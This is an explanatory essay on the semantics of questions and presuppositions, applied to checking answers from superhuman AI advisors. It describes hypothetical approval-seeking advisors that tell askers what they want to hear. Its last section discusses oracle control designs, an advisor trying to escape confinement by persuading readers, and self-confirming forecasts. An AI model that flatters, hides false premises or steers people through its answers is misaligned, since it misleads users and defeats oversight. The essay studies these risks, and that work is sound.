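# Posing questions to superhuman AI advisors so that their answers can be interpreted and checked

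## What counts as a question, an answer and a presupposition

An AI advisor is an AI system that people use to answer questions rather than to act for them. The older name for a system designed only for this is an oracle. When an advisor knows more than its users, or reasons in ways they cannot follow, they must judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. AI safety researchers have proposed several ways of restricting, training and checking such systems. An older field, the logic and semantics of questions, studies what a question is, what counts as an answer to it, and when it has no answer. According to Andrzej Wiśniewski's *Semantics of Questions* (2015), logicians first applied formal tools to questions in the 1920s and made most of their progress from the 1960s on, with linguists joining soon after.

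Suppose a pharmacologist has three candidate compounds, A, B and C, for a disease that nobody can yet treat. She asks an AI advisor which of them cures it. The advisor has modelled the disease in a way she cannot follow, and it replies "A". The reply is useful to her only if her question has an answer, she can tell which answer the advisor has given, and she has some way to check it. The logic of questions helps a good deal with deciding whether a question has an answer and how to interpret the reply, but much less with checking it.

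### Eight possible worlds and three theories

Semanticists model what a person does not know with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. For this question the worlds need to differ only in which compounds cure the disease, so three compounds give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 of them. Write w0 for the world in which none of the compounds cures, wA for the one in which A alone does, wAB for the one in which A and B do and C does not, and so on:

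W = {w0, wA, wB, wC, wAB, wAC, wBC, wABC}

A statement is then the set of worlds in which it is true. "A cures" is the set {wA, wAB, wAC, wABC}. Someone who learns a statement rules out every world outside its set.

In 1958 the philosopher Charles Hamblin wrote, "Knowing what counts as an answer is equivalent to knowing the question." In 1973 he turned this idea into a formal semantics in which a question is the set of its possible answers. The pharmacologist's question, for example, is the set of the statements "A cures", "B cures" and "C cures". The linguist Lauri Karttunen soon proposed that the set in each world should include only the answers that are true there, so in wAB it contains only "A cures" and "B cures". He granted that this difference from Hamblin was inessential.

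Hamblin's theory gives no criterion for which statements belong in such sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions* (revised by Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen in May 2026) objects that "only A and B cure" is also a sensible reply, yet the theory excludes it without giving grounds. Hamblin had also written in 1958 that possible answers are mutually exclusive and together exhaust the possibilities. The three-statement set meets neither condition, since two of its members are true in wAB and none is true in w0.

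The approach of Groenendijk and Stokhof (1984), in *On the Semantics of Questions and the Pragmatics of Answers*, fits both. They take a question to be a partition of the possible worlds, that is, a division into cells that do not overlap and leave nothing out. Two worlds share a cell exactly when the question has the same complete true answer in both. For "Which of the three cures?" that means:

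w and v share a cell if and only if the same compounds cure in w as in v

The eight worlds differ in nothing else, so each has its own cell. "Does A cure?" gives a coarser partition, with two cells of four worlds each. "Does any of them cure?" puts w0 in one cell and the other seven worlds in another.

Partitions make it easy to compare questions. Every cell of the which-question lies inside one cell of "Does A cure?", so a complete answer to the which-question also answers the yes/no question. Semanticists say that the which-question entails the yes/no one. Combining the partitions for "Does A cure?", "Does B cure?" and "Does C cure?" gives the same eight cells as the which-question. Groenendijk and Stokhof observe that any question with more than one possible answer can be built from yes/no questions in this way. Logicians also study when one question properly leads to another, which they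 call erotetic implication.

Partitions do not work if the pharmacologist needs just one compound that works and does not care about the rest. In wAB, learning either that A cures or that B cures is enough for her, so there is no single complete answer for the cell to stand for. The worlds wA and wAB would have to share a cell because "A cures" settles the matter in both, and wAB and wB would have to share one because "B cures" does. That would put wA and wB in the same cell, yet a person who knows only that the truth is wA or wB cannot name a compound that works.

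Inquisitive semantics, a framework that a group around Groenendijk and Roelofsen developed from the late 2000s, drops the requirement of a single complete answer. It takes the meaning of a question to be its resolution conditions, which are the set of all information states that settle it. Ciardelli's *Question Meaning = Resolution Conditions* (2017) argues that this view keeps the partition theory's neat account of how questions entail and combine with each other, while covering the cases that partitions miss. For the one-compound question, a set of worlds s settles the question when A cures in every world of s, B cures in every world of s, or C cures in every world of s. If s settles the question, so does every subset of s, because extra information never unsettles a question.

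An earlier version of inquisitive semantics recorded only which pairs of worlds belong together and let the pairs overlap. The example shows why this failed. Suppose the pharmacologist has learned that exactly two of the compounds cure, which leaves wAB, wAC and wBC. Any two of these worlds have a compound in common, so each pair by itself would settle her question. But no compound is common to all three, so she still cannot name one that cures.

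Ciardelli proves that partitions can represent exactly those questions that have one complete answer in every world. Every day, people ask AI systems questions that partitions cannot represent, including requests for an example ("Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?"), requests for an approximate value (where several overlapping ranges are all correct), and questions that offer a choice (such as a request for someone's phone number or email address).

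### Presuppositions, and the status of "none of them"

A direct answer is a statement that settles a question exactly as the asker put it. The logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel wrote in their 1976 book on questions that it "completely, but just completely, answers the question". A direct answer may be false, so "B cures" is a direct answer to the one-compound question even in wA.

The words of a question often leave its direct answers open. Belnap's remedy was to split a question into a subject, which lays out the alternatives, and a request, which specifies how many of the alternatives the asker wants, whether she wants all the true ones, and whether the items named have to be different things. (The last condition matters if A and C might turn out to be two trade names for one molecule.) "Which of the three compounds cures?" can carry several different requests:

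| What the asker requests | Direct answers | What the question presupposes | Status of "none of them" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 3: "A cures", "B cures", "C cures" | At least one cures | Corrective |
| The single one that works | 3: "A cures and the others do not", and so on | Exactly one cures | Corrective |
| The full list, with at least one entry | 7: one for each world except w0 | At least one cures | Corrective |
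| The full list, possibly empty (the partition) | 8: one for each world | Nothing about how many cure | Direct |

On Belnap and Steel's definition, a question presupposes a statement when the question can have a true direct answer only if the statement is true. This holds if every direct answer entails the statement. The single-compound question has three direct answers, one of which is "A cures and the others do not". Each of them entails that exactly one compound cures, so the question presupposes that exactly one does.

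A question is sound when at least one of its direct answers is true. In wAB the one-example question is sound and the single-compound question is unsound, although the two may be worded identically. A question can be unsound even when one of its presuppositions is true. The single-compound question presupposes both that at least one compound cures and that exactly one does. In wAB the weaker presupposition is true, but the question has no true direct answer. Wiśniewski calls a presupposition prospective if it is strong enough to guarantee a true direct answer. Here that presupposition is "exactly one cures". A person who wants to know whether her question is safe to ask should check that presupposition rather than a weaker one.

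When a question's presupposition is false, the right reply is a corrective answer, which denies the presupposition instead of choosing among the direct answers. For example, if a question presupposes that exactly one compound works, "none of them" corrects it when none works, and "A and B both do" corrects it when two work.

In the partition theory, by contrast, "none of them" is a direct answer, just as "only A" is, because Groenendijk and Stokhof include "nobody" as a cell in the partition for "who" questions. Every world lies in some cell, so every question is sound in every world. Wiśniewski remarks that a theory of this kind excludes risky questions, which lack a true direct answer in some possible circumstances. The usual fix, described by Ciardelli, is to partition only the worlds in which the presuppositions hold. This leaves out w0, so "none of them" is again a corrective answer.

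Hamblin's theory can also be set up either to count "nobody called" as an answer to "Who called?" or to exclude it. His set of answers contains only positive ones, but Dekker, Aloni and Groenendijk (2016), in *Questions*, mention that adding "nobody called" would let a single rule cover both who-questions and yes/no questions. Plain English wording can be ambiguous too. "Is it A, B or C that cures?" can be a yes/no question, to which "no" is a direct answer, or a request to pick one of three, to which "none" is a correction.

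Whether "none of them" counts as a direct answer can matter when the question is put to an AI advisor, though it mostly doesn't between two people in conversation, who will understand the reply either way. If a developer limits the advisor to a list of direct answers, it can report that all three compounds fail only if that answer is on the list. Likewise, if an evaluator marks a reply right only when it matches an item on the list, that report can be marked right only if it is listed.

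### Partial answers and relevance

Many useful replies do not settle the question by themselves. Suppose the advisor tells the pharmacologist that A or B cures, perhaps both. This rules out w0 and wC and leaves six cells of the partition. The reply "C does not cure" rules out four cells and leaves four. Both are partial answers in Groenendijk and Stokhof's sense, since each rules out at least one cell but leaves more than one. A complete answer leaves a single cell.

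The two replies are not equivalent for the one-example question, whose three answers overlap. "A or B cures" guarantees that at least one of the first two answers is true, but it rules out none of the three, because C might cure as well. "C does not cure" rules out the third answer but guarantees nothing about the other two, which may both be false. Wiśniewski calls "A or B cures" a partial answer and "C does not cure" an eliminative one. An advisor that works by elimination can therefore keep ruling out candidates from a list that contains no true answer.

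The partition also defines relevance. A reply is relevant when it rules out at least one possible answer to the question. "C is the cheapest to make" is true in some worlds of every cell, so it is irrelevant here and not even a partial answer. The same is true of "I don't know".

Groenendijk and Stokhof make all this depend on what the asker already knows. Suppose the pharmacologist knows from earlier work that exactly one of the compounds cures, so only wA, wB and wC remain open for her. "Neither A nor B" then leaves only wC and is a complete answer. Her colleague, who does not know about the earlier work, gets only a partial answer from the same words, because w0 is still open for him.

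The definition excludes one kind of helpful reply. "If A blocks the enzyme, then it cures" rules out neither that A cures nor that it doesn't. But it gives the pharmacologist a new question, whether A blocks the enzyme, which she may be able to settle in her own lab. Groenendijk and Stokhof call this an indirect answer. They admit that their condition of relevance wrongly excludes such answers, and they set them aside only because a proper account would need a model of what each speaker knows about the other's knowledge. For someone who has to check what an advisor says, a reply that points to a test she can run may be more useful than a complete answer she cannot test.

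People also often type one question while pursuing another. In a 1996 paper on the structure of discourse, the linguist Craige Roberts treated a conversation as a joint inquiry in which the speakers at any point have accepted some question as the one to answer, called the question under discussion. Answering it usually helps to answer larger questions. On her account, an assertion is relevant if it at least partly answers the question under discussion, and a further question is relevant if it belongs to a strategy for answering that one.

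Suppose the pharmacologist types "Does A cure?" because she is trying to find out which of the three does. The reply "B does" is irrelevant to the question she typed, since it is compatible with both yes and no, but it rules out half of the eight cells in the question she is pursuing. A bare "no" completely answers what she typed but leaves four of those cells open. Whether a reply is relevant therefore depends on what she is trying to find out, which the advisor may not be able to tell from her sentence. How useful a relevant reply is for the decision she has to make is a separate issue.

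### What the reply "A" tells the pharmacologist

If the advisor took the question as a request for an example, its one-word reply "A" means that A cures and leaves open whether B and C do. If it took the question as a request for the full list, "A" means that A cures and the other two do not. In wAB the first statement is true and the second is false. A pharmacologist who reads the reply as a full list will therefore wrongly reject B, even if the reply was correct as the advisor meant it. Dekker and colleagues report that semanticists have not settled whether questions have two meanings here or one meaning from which the other derives. The pharmacologist can avoid the ambiguity without settling that debate by asking for every compound that cures, or by asking a yes/no question about each of the three.

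The theories also disagree about which replies count as answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their verdicts on "Who was the President of the USA in 1978?" Most theorists accept only whole statements such as "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978". Pavel Tichý accepted only the bare name. David Braun counts any information about the subject matter, so he would accept "someone over three inches tall" as a correct but unhelpful answer. By his standard, an advisor would answer the pharmacologist correctly by telling her that the compound contains carbon. The Encyclopedia concludes that there is no single everyday notion of an answer, and that each theory must state which notion it means. Anyone who scores an advisor must do the same, because two teams that agree on the pharmacology could otherwise mark the same replies for correctness and get different totals.

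Short replies can also hide misunderstandings. The reply "A" means that A cures if the question was "Which compound cures?", but that A does not cure if the question was "Which compound does not cure?" In the family of theories that Dekker and colleagues call structured meanings, a question is a statement with a gap in it, and the short reply fills the gap. If the advisor and the asker have different gaps in mind, a short reply will not show it, but a full sentence usually will.

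A reply can also pick out the right thing in the wrong terms for the person asking. Suppose the advisor replies that the most soluble of the three compounds cures and the others do not. This is a complete answer for a pharmacologist who knows which compound is the most soluble. If she instead wrongly believes that it is B, the true reply leaves her with a false answer. Groenendijk and Stokhof work through such cases and also show the reverse, in which a false statement and a false belief together produce a true answer, though never, on their account, knowledge.

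Names do not always solve this problem. Dekker and colleagues describe work by Maria Aloni on questions such as "Who is Sandra Roelofs?" A teacher asking this in a classroom wants a description, while a guest asking it at a party wants her pointed out. Similarly, a chemical formula may identify a compound perfectly but not help someone whose vials have only coloured labels.

Even a reply that the pharmacologist reads correctly may not give her knowledge. Jaakko Hintikka analysed asking a question as demanding to be given knowledge of the answer. Knowing which compounds cure seems to require more than true beliefs about the ones that do. If the facts are as in wAB and she believes that all three cure, she is right about A and B, but most people would still deny that she knows which compounds cure. The correct reply "A" would leave her false belief about C in place. Benjamin George argues that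 such false beliefs prevent even the modest kind of knowledge that one example could provide, and experiments he ran with Jonathan Phillips support him.

Groenendijk and Stokhof distinguish between having an answer, having a true answer and knowing an answer. But under their rule for how knowledge grows, someone who hears a true statement compatible with her beliefs immediately knows it. That is a fair simplification for a theory of cooperative conversation, where people mostly have grounds to trust each other. However, it ignores the difficulty of consulting an advisor whose reasoning nobody can follow, because the pharmacologist hears the same words, "A cures", whether or not they are true.

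### How far the wording fixes the possible answers

The wording of a yes/no question supplies both possible answers. The question can still presuppose something: "Did A pass its trial?" presupposes that a trial took place. A question that lists alternatives, like "Is it A, B or C?", also supplies its possible answers, once the asker has made clear that she doesn't want a yes or a no.

Which-questions vary more in how clearly they define their possible answers. "Which of these three compounds cures the disease?" has a short list of possible answers and "What is the smallest prime number greater than 12?" has an infinite list, but anyone who understands either question can recognise a possible answer. This is harder with "Which compound cures the disease?", because the range of compounds is open and the asker may not know a name for the right one.

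Why-questions leave much more unsaid. In Bas van Fraassen's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a why-question has three parts: a topic, which is the statement to be explained; a contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives; and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason the asker wants. "Why does A cure the disease?" may mean why A does so when B does not, or why A cures the disease rather than merely slowing it. An answer to one of these questions may not answer the other. The asker may also want either a mechanism or evidence that A works at all. Van Fraassen argues that nobody has posed a particular question until someone specifies the contrast class.

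His account also shows how a why-question can be legitimate and still have no answer. Suppose ten people have untreated syphilis and one of them develops paresis, a late complication, purely by chance. If we ask why he developed it and the other nine did not, there is no answer, because nothing made him more likely to develop it than they were. The question is easy to answer if we compare him with two people who never had syphilis, because he had the disease that leads to paresis and they did not.

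Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen put no limits on the relation of relevance, so that almost anything could answer almost any why-question. Other philosophers have tried to restrict what counts as an answer. Sylvain Bromberger required that an answer, together with a law of a special form and other premises, entail the fact to be explained, and Bradford Skow holds that answers always cite causes or grounds. Both proposals have met counterexamples or objections. Kitcher and Salmon's objection matters in practice because a person who asks an advisor a bare "why" lets the advisor choose the contrast and the kind of reason, and she may not be able to tell from a fluent explanation which choice it made.

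Questions about what to do are looser still. Their possible answers are courses of action, so someone has to say which ones are open, and what makes one better than another depends on aims as well as facts. In a 2025 paper discussed in the revised Encyclopedia entry, Ethan Jerzak and Alexander Kocurek argue that knowing what to do is not just a matter of knowing that a statement is true. In their example, Parry ought to go to one of two parties, and either will do. He knows this, but he does not know what to do until he intends to go to a particular one.

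The pharmacologist can end up in Parry's position. Suppose drugs A and B are both cures, equally safe and equally cheap, and her hospital can afford to produce only one. The strongest recommendation the facts support is "produce A or B". An advisor that replies "produce A" has chosen between them for her, and she could easily read the reply as a finding that A is the better drug.

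## How an ill-posed question produces an unusable or misleading answer

The hospital's question about which drug to produce left a choice open, and the advisor made it without saying so. A question is ill-posed if it is unsound, meaning that none of its direct answers is true, or if its wording is too ambiguous or incomplete to determine a single set of direct answers. Five such defects are common, and some are much easier than others to notice from the reply.

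### Five defects

Suppose the pharmacologist asks which of her three compounds failed last year's trial, but there was no trial. If she expects at least one name, every direct answer, such as "A failed" or "A and B failed", entails that a trial took place, so no direct answer is true. Her question about the single compound that cures is unsound in the same way when two of them do. Theorists disagree about how many questions presuppose that something exists. *Asking and Answering* (Cordes, 2021) describes a proposal by Floris Roelofsen on which "Nowhere" is an acceptable answer to "Where is god?" and contradicts nothing in the question.

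A list of alternatives can leave out the true one. *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* (Falbo, 2024) gives the example "Is Toronto in Italy, or in France?" Toronto is in exactly one country, but the question doesn't list it. Like "Is it A, B or C that cures?", the question can be read as a request to pick one, which is unsound because neither option is true, or as a yes/no question, to which "no" is a true answer. Enguehard's *Explaining presupposition projection in (coordinations of) polar questions* explains that falling intonation at the end suggests the first reading and rising intonation the second. A typed question has no intonation, so an advisor has to guess which reading the asker intends.

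An ambiguous word can give a question two partitions. "Is A or B the stronger drug?" could mean which drug works at a lower dose or which has the larger maximum effect. Ignoring ties, there are four possible worlds, and each reading splits them into different pairs. If A works at a lower dose and B has the larger maximum effect, the reply "A" is true on the first reading and false on the second. Either reading is a well-posed question, but the wording doesn't show which one the asker means.

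A term may also refer to nothing. Eighteenth-century chemists explained burning by the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. "How much phlogiston is in this metal?" has direct answers such as "two grams", which are not true. It is less clear whether "none" is true. *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (Lewis, 1979) notes that some theorists hold that a sentence with a failed presupposition is false, and others that it is neither true nor false. "None" is true if "this metal contains some phlogiston" is false, but probably has no truth value if that sentence lacks one. *An Overview of Cooperative Answering* (Gaasterland, Godfrey and Minker, 1992) describes an early system by Colmerauer and Pique that marked sentences with failed presuppositions "undefined" rather than false.

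The question "Which policy is best?" does not specify a standard. A policy can be best by cost or by lives saved, and until someone picks a standard, "X is best" is not a definite statement that could be true or false. Rosa (2025) says in *Rejecting the Question* that in such cases the words fail to express a question at all, because the context does not supply something they need. He says the same of unresolved ambiguity. However, an ambiguous word usually has a few readings that an advisor can list, while people might rank policies by endlessly many standards. Leaving out the standard is harmless if one policy beats the others by every standard the asker might have in mind.

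Questions whose answers change what they predict raise a separate problem, since the wording may be faultless.

### Three ways of answering

How much a reply can reveal depends on the kind of advisor giving it, as three simplified types illustrate. A literal advisor finds whatever fits the words of the question and reports only that. A cooperative advisor corrects the question where necessary. An approval-seeking advisor gives the reply that the asker is likely to rate most highly.

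| Question and facts | Literal reply | Cooperative reply | Approval-seeking reply | Could the asker notice the defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Which compounds failed last year's trial?" There was no trial. | "None" | "There was no trial last year" | "Only C", which she already doubted | Not from "none", which suggests that all three passed |
| "Which one of the three cures?" A and B both do. | "A, B" | "Two of them do, A and B" | "A", her favourite | Yes from "A, B"; not from "A" |
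| "Is it A, B or C that cures?" Only D does. | "None of them" | "None of them, but D does" | "A" | Partly: "none of them" could also mean that nothing cures |
| "Is A or B the stronger drug?" It depends on the sense. | "A" | "A works at a lower dose, but B has the larger maximum effect" | "A" | No |
| "How much phlogiston is in this metal?" There is no such substance. | "None" | "Phlogiston does not exist" | "About two grams" | Not from "none", which suggests that the metal has lost its phlogiston |
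| "Which policy is best?" She has given no standard. | No result, or the winner by some built-in standard | "X costs least and Y saves the most lives. Which matters more to you?" | "X", which she seems to prefer | Only if there is no result |

The asker can never detect the defect from the approval-seeking replies, because each has the form of an ordinary direct answer. Among the literal replies, she can tell from "A, B" that the answer is not unique, because she sees two names where she expected one. She cannot tell from "None" that the trial is missing, because she would have received the same reply if the trial had gone well. In general, she can notice a defect from the reply alone only if a well-posed question would not have produced that reply. Researchers have tested how closely current AI models resemble each of these answerers.

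### The course that nobody taught

Database engineers encountered the problem with "none" as an answer in the 1970s. S. Jerrold Kaplan, then at the University of Pennsylvania, built CO-OP, a system that answered English questions from a standard database. His *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions* (1978) describes an imagined exchange with a typical system of the time. A user asks which students got an F in the course CIS500 in spring 1977, and the system replies "Nil", meaning the empty set. She asks whether anyone failed, and it replies "No". She asks how many people passed, and it replies "Zero". Finally she asks whether the university gave the course that term, and it again replies "No".

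All four replies are true. The best-known version of the story is in Kaplan's *Cooperative Responses from a Portable Natural Language Query System* (1982). As Gaasterland and colleagues retell it, a student asks who passed a course and is told "No one", which may leave him thinking that the course is very hard. He then asks who failed it and who taught it, and gets the same answer both times. Kaplan called this behaviour stonewalling.

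Kaplan reasoned from the convention that people ask a question only if, as far as they know, more than one direct answer could be true. An asker who thought that a presupposition was false would know that no direct answer could be true, so asking the question shows that she doesn't think the presupposition is false. Kaplan saw that the same reasoning covers a wider class of assumptions, which he called presumptions. A presumption is a statement that all but one of the direct answers entail. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" presumes that Sandy took them, because "yes" entails it and "no" does not. Someone who believed that Sandy had not taken them would know that the answer was "no" and would have no reason to ask.

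A question with a false presumption is sound, since it has one true direct answer, but that answer is misleading. If a pharmacologist asks which compounds failed a trial that never took place, and she allows for an empty list, "none" is a true direct answer. It still misleads her, because her question presumes that the trial took place and the answer doesn't correct this. Checking that a question is sound therefore does not ensure that a true answer is safe. In Kaplan's view, a respondent who notices a false presumption has to correct it, because failing to do so implicitly confirms it.

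CO-OP found false presumptions by treating the question as a graph. "Which students got Fs in Linguistics courses?" becomes a chain of four sets (students, Fs, courses and linguistics) joined by relations. The user presumes that none of the chain's nine smaller connected pieces is empty, for example that there are linguistics courses and that some students got Fs. When the whole query came back empty, CO-OP checked these pieces and reported a smallest empty one, as in "I don't know of any linguistics courses." The user can infer "none" from this reply and also learns why. The method uses only the structure of the question and the contents of the database, so it needs no special knowledge of universities.

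Kaplan tried CO-OP on a working database of research projects at the National Center for Atmospheric Research. In his sample session, a department head looking for funds asks who sponsors active projects in mass storage, and CO-OP replies that it knows of no projects in mass storage. But when the same user asks for "the contact" at NASA headquarters, which presumes there is only one, CO-OP lists several without comment.

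Fred Damerau of IBM doubted that such corrections were worth the effort. In *A Note on the Utility of Computing Inferences* (1981), he examined the 788 queries that users put to another system, TQA, in 1978. About a third contained presuppositions of the kind Kaplan studied. But only six queries, less than 1 percent of the total, both returned nothing and rested on assumptions that might reasonably have been wrong.

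In a reply that appeared alongside Damerau's note, Aravind Joshi and Kaplan wrote that TQA's users evidently knew their database well and that even a rare misleading answer can do great damage. Suppose an official asks whether large businesses pay property tax on any of the land they own in a certain area. The system might answer "no" because large businesses own no land there, which could lead to lawsuits and investigations. Damerau agreed about the users and added that people who know their data tend to check strange answers. People who consult an advisor that knows more than they do often cannot tell which answers are strange, so Damerau's figure probably understates the problem for them.

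CO-OP also missed some cases because it checked presumptions only when a query returned no results. In an example Damerau credits to his colleague Warren Plath, a user asks what zone parcels 5 and 6 are in. If the database contains only parcel 5, the system may name that parcel's zone, and the user may conclude that both parcels are in it.

### How a reply confirms what it never states

The philosopher David Lewis gave a general account of how unstated assumptions take hold. He compared a conversation to a baseball game, in which the score determines what counts as correct play. In a conversation, the score includes what the participants take for granted. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has played incorrectly, because the rules require four. But when someone in a conversation says something that requires a new presupposition, the participants usually begin to take it for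 granted at that moment, as long as nobody objects. Lewis called this the rule of accommodation. For example, saying "The king of France is bald" makes it a shared assumption that France has one king, unless someone replies "But France has three kings!"

Robert Stalnaker, in *Common Ground* (2002), explains accommodation by what speakers believe about each other. Alice says she has to pick up her sister at the airport, and Bob doesn't know she has a sister. He assumes Alice would know, so he comes to believe that she has one. This then becomes part of their common ground, which is what everyone accepts for the purposes of the conversation, believes that everyone accepts, and so on.

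In that example, the person who introduces the presupposition knows the subject, whereas someone questioning an advisor usually knows less than the advisor. The pharmacologist assumes that there was a trial, and the advisor does not question it. She may reason that the advisor would know if there had been no trial and would have told her. She then takes its silence as evidence for the trial, and the more she thinks the advisor knows, the stronger that evidence seems. She may have only half remembered a trial before she asked. The reply "none" appears to confirm it, although the advisor never stated that a trial took place. An evaluator who checks only whether each statement in the reply is true will not find the error.

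Still, correcting every false presupposition would be tiresome and sometimes pointless. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice says that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass contains Perrier, but he also knows whom she means, so he may accept the description for the sake of the conversation without believing it. In another, Alice asks "how old is he?" about the baby daughter Bob is holding, and he can correct her in passing by replying "She is ten months old." An advisor that lets some errors pass has to judge which of them matter to the asker. The asker cannot tell from its silence whether it shares her assumption or is only going along with it.

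### Rejecting a question, and whether to ask it

An advisor that replies "I don't know" also leaves a false presupposition in place. Someone who says they don't know how much phlogiston a metal contains seems to allow that it contains some. Epistemologists traditionally recognise three attitudes to a yes/no question: believing yes, believing no, and being undecided. Rosa argues for a fourth, rejecting the question, which means treating it as having no true direct answer. For example, you reject the question of how bananas fly because you deny that they fly. Being undecided, by contrast, means regarding each answer as possibly true.

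Rosa holds that people can reject yes/no questions too. He rejects the question of whether Alice in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* likes porridge, because the story does not settle it. This example is more contentious, since anyone who thinks that every statement is either true or false cannot coherently reject a yes/no question. Rosa replies that he only needs to claim that people do reject such questions, whether or not they are right to.

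He also points out that people can reject a question only if the words express one. An advisor can cooperate by rejecting the question about the missing trial or the one about phlogiston and saying why. But "Which policy is best?" doesn't express a question until it includes a standard for "best", so the advisor should ask for one.

In *The Knowledge Norm for Inquiry*, Willard-Kyle (2023) argues that one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true, complete and direct answer. On this view, a detective should not ask who committed the murder without enough evidence to know that there was one. Willard-Kyle adds the more familiar norm that one should not inquire into what one already knows, so a person may inquire only when they know that there is an answer but do not know what it is. The first norm has some support from conversation, since "I don't know that Russell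 quit smoking, but why did he quit?" sounds wrong.

Falbo thinks that this norm is too strict. In her example, Gertrude wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking, when he never did. She may have strong but misleading evidence that he quit, and looking into the question may be her best way to discover the mistake. Falbo therefore proposes a more modest norm, that one should not inquire into a question when it is rational to be sure that doing so will not improve one's epistemic position on it. One can improve that position by losing a false belief as well as by finding an answer.

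Falbo's norm is better suited to people who consult an advisor, because they often cannot know beforehand whether their questions have answers. But Falbo's defence of Gertrude works only if the inquiry can expose Gertrude's mistake. A cooperative advisor will tell her that Russell never quit, but one that seeks approval may tell her that he quit for his health, which would leave her worse off than before she asked.

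Gertrude can protect herself by asking first whether Russell quit and then why, even in a single sentence. Enguehard observes that "Is the Syldavian monarch a progressive?" presupposes that Syldavia is a monarchy, but "Is Syldavia a monarchy, and is the Syldavian monarch a progressive?" does not. Similarly, the pharmacologist could ask "Was there a trial last year, and did A pass it?" This works only for presuppositions that the asker has thought to doubt. She depends on the advisor to correct the others.

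### When the asker cannot follow the correction

A correction helps only if the asker understands it. Kaplan could largely assume this, because CO-OP built its corrections from pieces of the user's own question. Phrasing the question differently would produce a different correction, and Kaplan saw this as an advantage because the reply would always be in terms the user understood.

Corrections that draw on knowledge of the subject lose this guarantee. Gaasterland and colleagues describe a system by Kathleen McCoy that handled questions such as "Where are the gills on a whale?" It inferred that the user probably thought whales were fish, and replied that whales have no gills and breathe through lungs. Anyone who knows what lungs are can easily follow this reply. Another system, by Annie Gal, explained a failed query by citing the general rules that made it impossible to satisfy. Several rules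 could be involved, and the explanations could become complicated enough to try the user's patience, so the system let users limit the explanations in advance. Such a limit keeps the correction readable but may cut out the part the user needed.

Sometimes the respondent cannot even tell what to correct. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice gestures towards a group of women and says "she is the senior senator from California", and Bob doesn't know which one she means. He knows she is presupposing something about a particular woman, but not what, so he can only ask.

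The phlogiston question presents the opposite difficulty, because the advisor knows exactly what is wrong. The answer "There is no phlogiston" uses only words an eighteenth-century chemist already knows, so he would understand it, though he might not believe it. But to tell him what he should have asked instead, the advisor would have to explain oxygen and how a burning metal combines with it and gains weight. This is a small case of ontology mismatch, in which the advisor models the world using different concepts from the ones people use to ask about it. Until the chemist learns the new concept, he can know that his question was bad but still be unable to improve it.

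## The case for restricting the questions and the answers: oracle designs

Some AI safety researchers plan for something worse than an approval-seeking advisor: one that chooses its replies to further its own aims. They argue that people could still consult such an advisor safely by restricting which questions they ask, how it can reply and how they score its replies.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examine several methods of controlling an oracle and conclude that oracles might be safer than unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous, because an answer can do harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume that the advisor is perfectly confined and can get out only by influencing the people who read its replies. They mention informal games in which one person played the advisor and tried, with surprising success, to talk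 another into releasing it.

Their other assumptions are deliberately pessimistic: the advisor is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets the largest possible reward for escaping, and at least one of its possible replies would lead to its release. A design that is safe on these assumptions should also be safe for weaker advisors. People would need to control only what earns the advisor reward and which replies can reach them, both of which are easier to control than its motives. They would not need to know whether it was honest or to follow its reasoning.

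### Forecasts that change what they predict

An advisor with no wish to escape can still cause trouble if it earns reward for accurate forecasts and people act on them. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, a company would make a profit of 6 if the advisor said nothing. Investors and customers react to the forecast, so the actual profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of whatever the advisor predicts:

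profit = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × forecast

A forecast of 6 produces a profit of 7.8, and a forecast of 7.8 produces a profit of 8.88. Only a forecast of 10.5 is exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The advisor would earn the most by announcing 10.5, a self-confirming prediction, meaning one that comes true only because people know about it.

The question "What will the profit be?" is perfectly worded and has one true direct answer, but which answer is true depends on which one the advisor gives. Armstrong's *Predicting perverse donors* gives a more extreme example. A donor who has already written a cheque for £1,000,000, and could give up to £2,000,000, asks you to predict the amount before he gives it. Regardless of the cheque, the only accurate prediction is £0 if he then gives £1 less than you predict, down to £0, and £2,000,000 if he gives £1 more, up to his limit.

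Suppose he gives £1 more than you predict, but nothing if you predict over £1,999,999. The question of how much he will give is sound, because he will give some amount, but every direct answer becomes false when you announce it. This can happen only because his donation drops suddenly when the prediction passes £1,999,999. When the outcome varies continuously with the prediction and stays within a fixed range, at least one prediction is self-confirming.

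Armstrong grants that real donors seldom behave like this. He worries more about forecasts that change people's plans. An owner whose company makes $100,000 a year might hear a forecast of zero, conclude that the advisor has foreseen a disaster, and close the company, making the forecast true. Forecasts can also make themselves false, as when investors hear that a share is underpriced and buy it until it no longer is. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers how likely a recognised market oracle's predictions are to be self-negating rather than self-fulfilling.

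An advisor scored for accuracy may give a forecast that turns out wrong once it is announced, if the announcement affects the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome does best, on average, by stating what it really expects. One such rule penalises the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting bankruptcy as 1 and survival as 0 in the following example. Suppose the chance that a company goes bankrupt is 24% plus 0.4 times the probability the advisor announces. The self-confirming forecast is 40%, because 24 + 16 = 40, and its average penalty is 0.24. If the advisor announces 20% instead, the real chance is 32% and the average penalty is 0.232. This forecast is wrong by twelve percentage points but scores better, because announcing it makes the company's fate easier to predict.

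Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. For any rule that strictly favours honesty when forecasts do not affect the outcome, forecasts can influence the outcome in some way that makes an inaccurate forecast score best. If there are only two possible outcomes and the influence is limited, a designer can choose a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close as she likes to a self-confirming one. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this.

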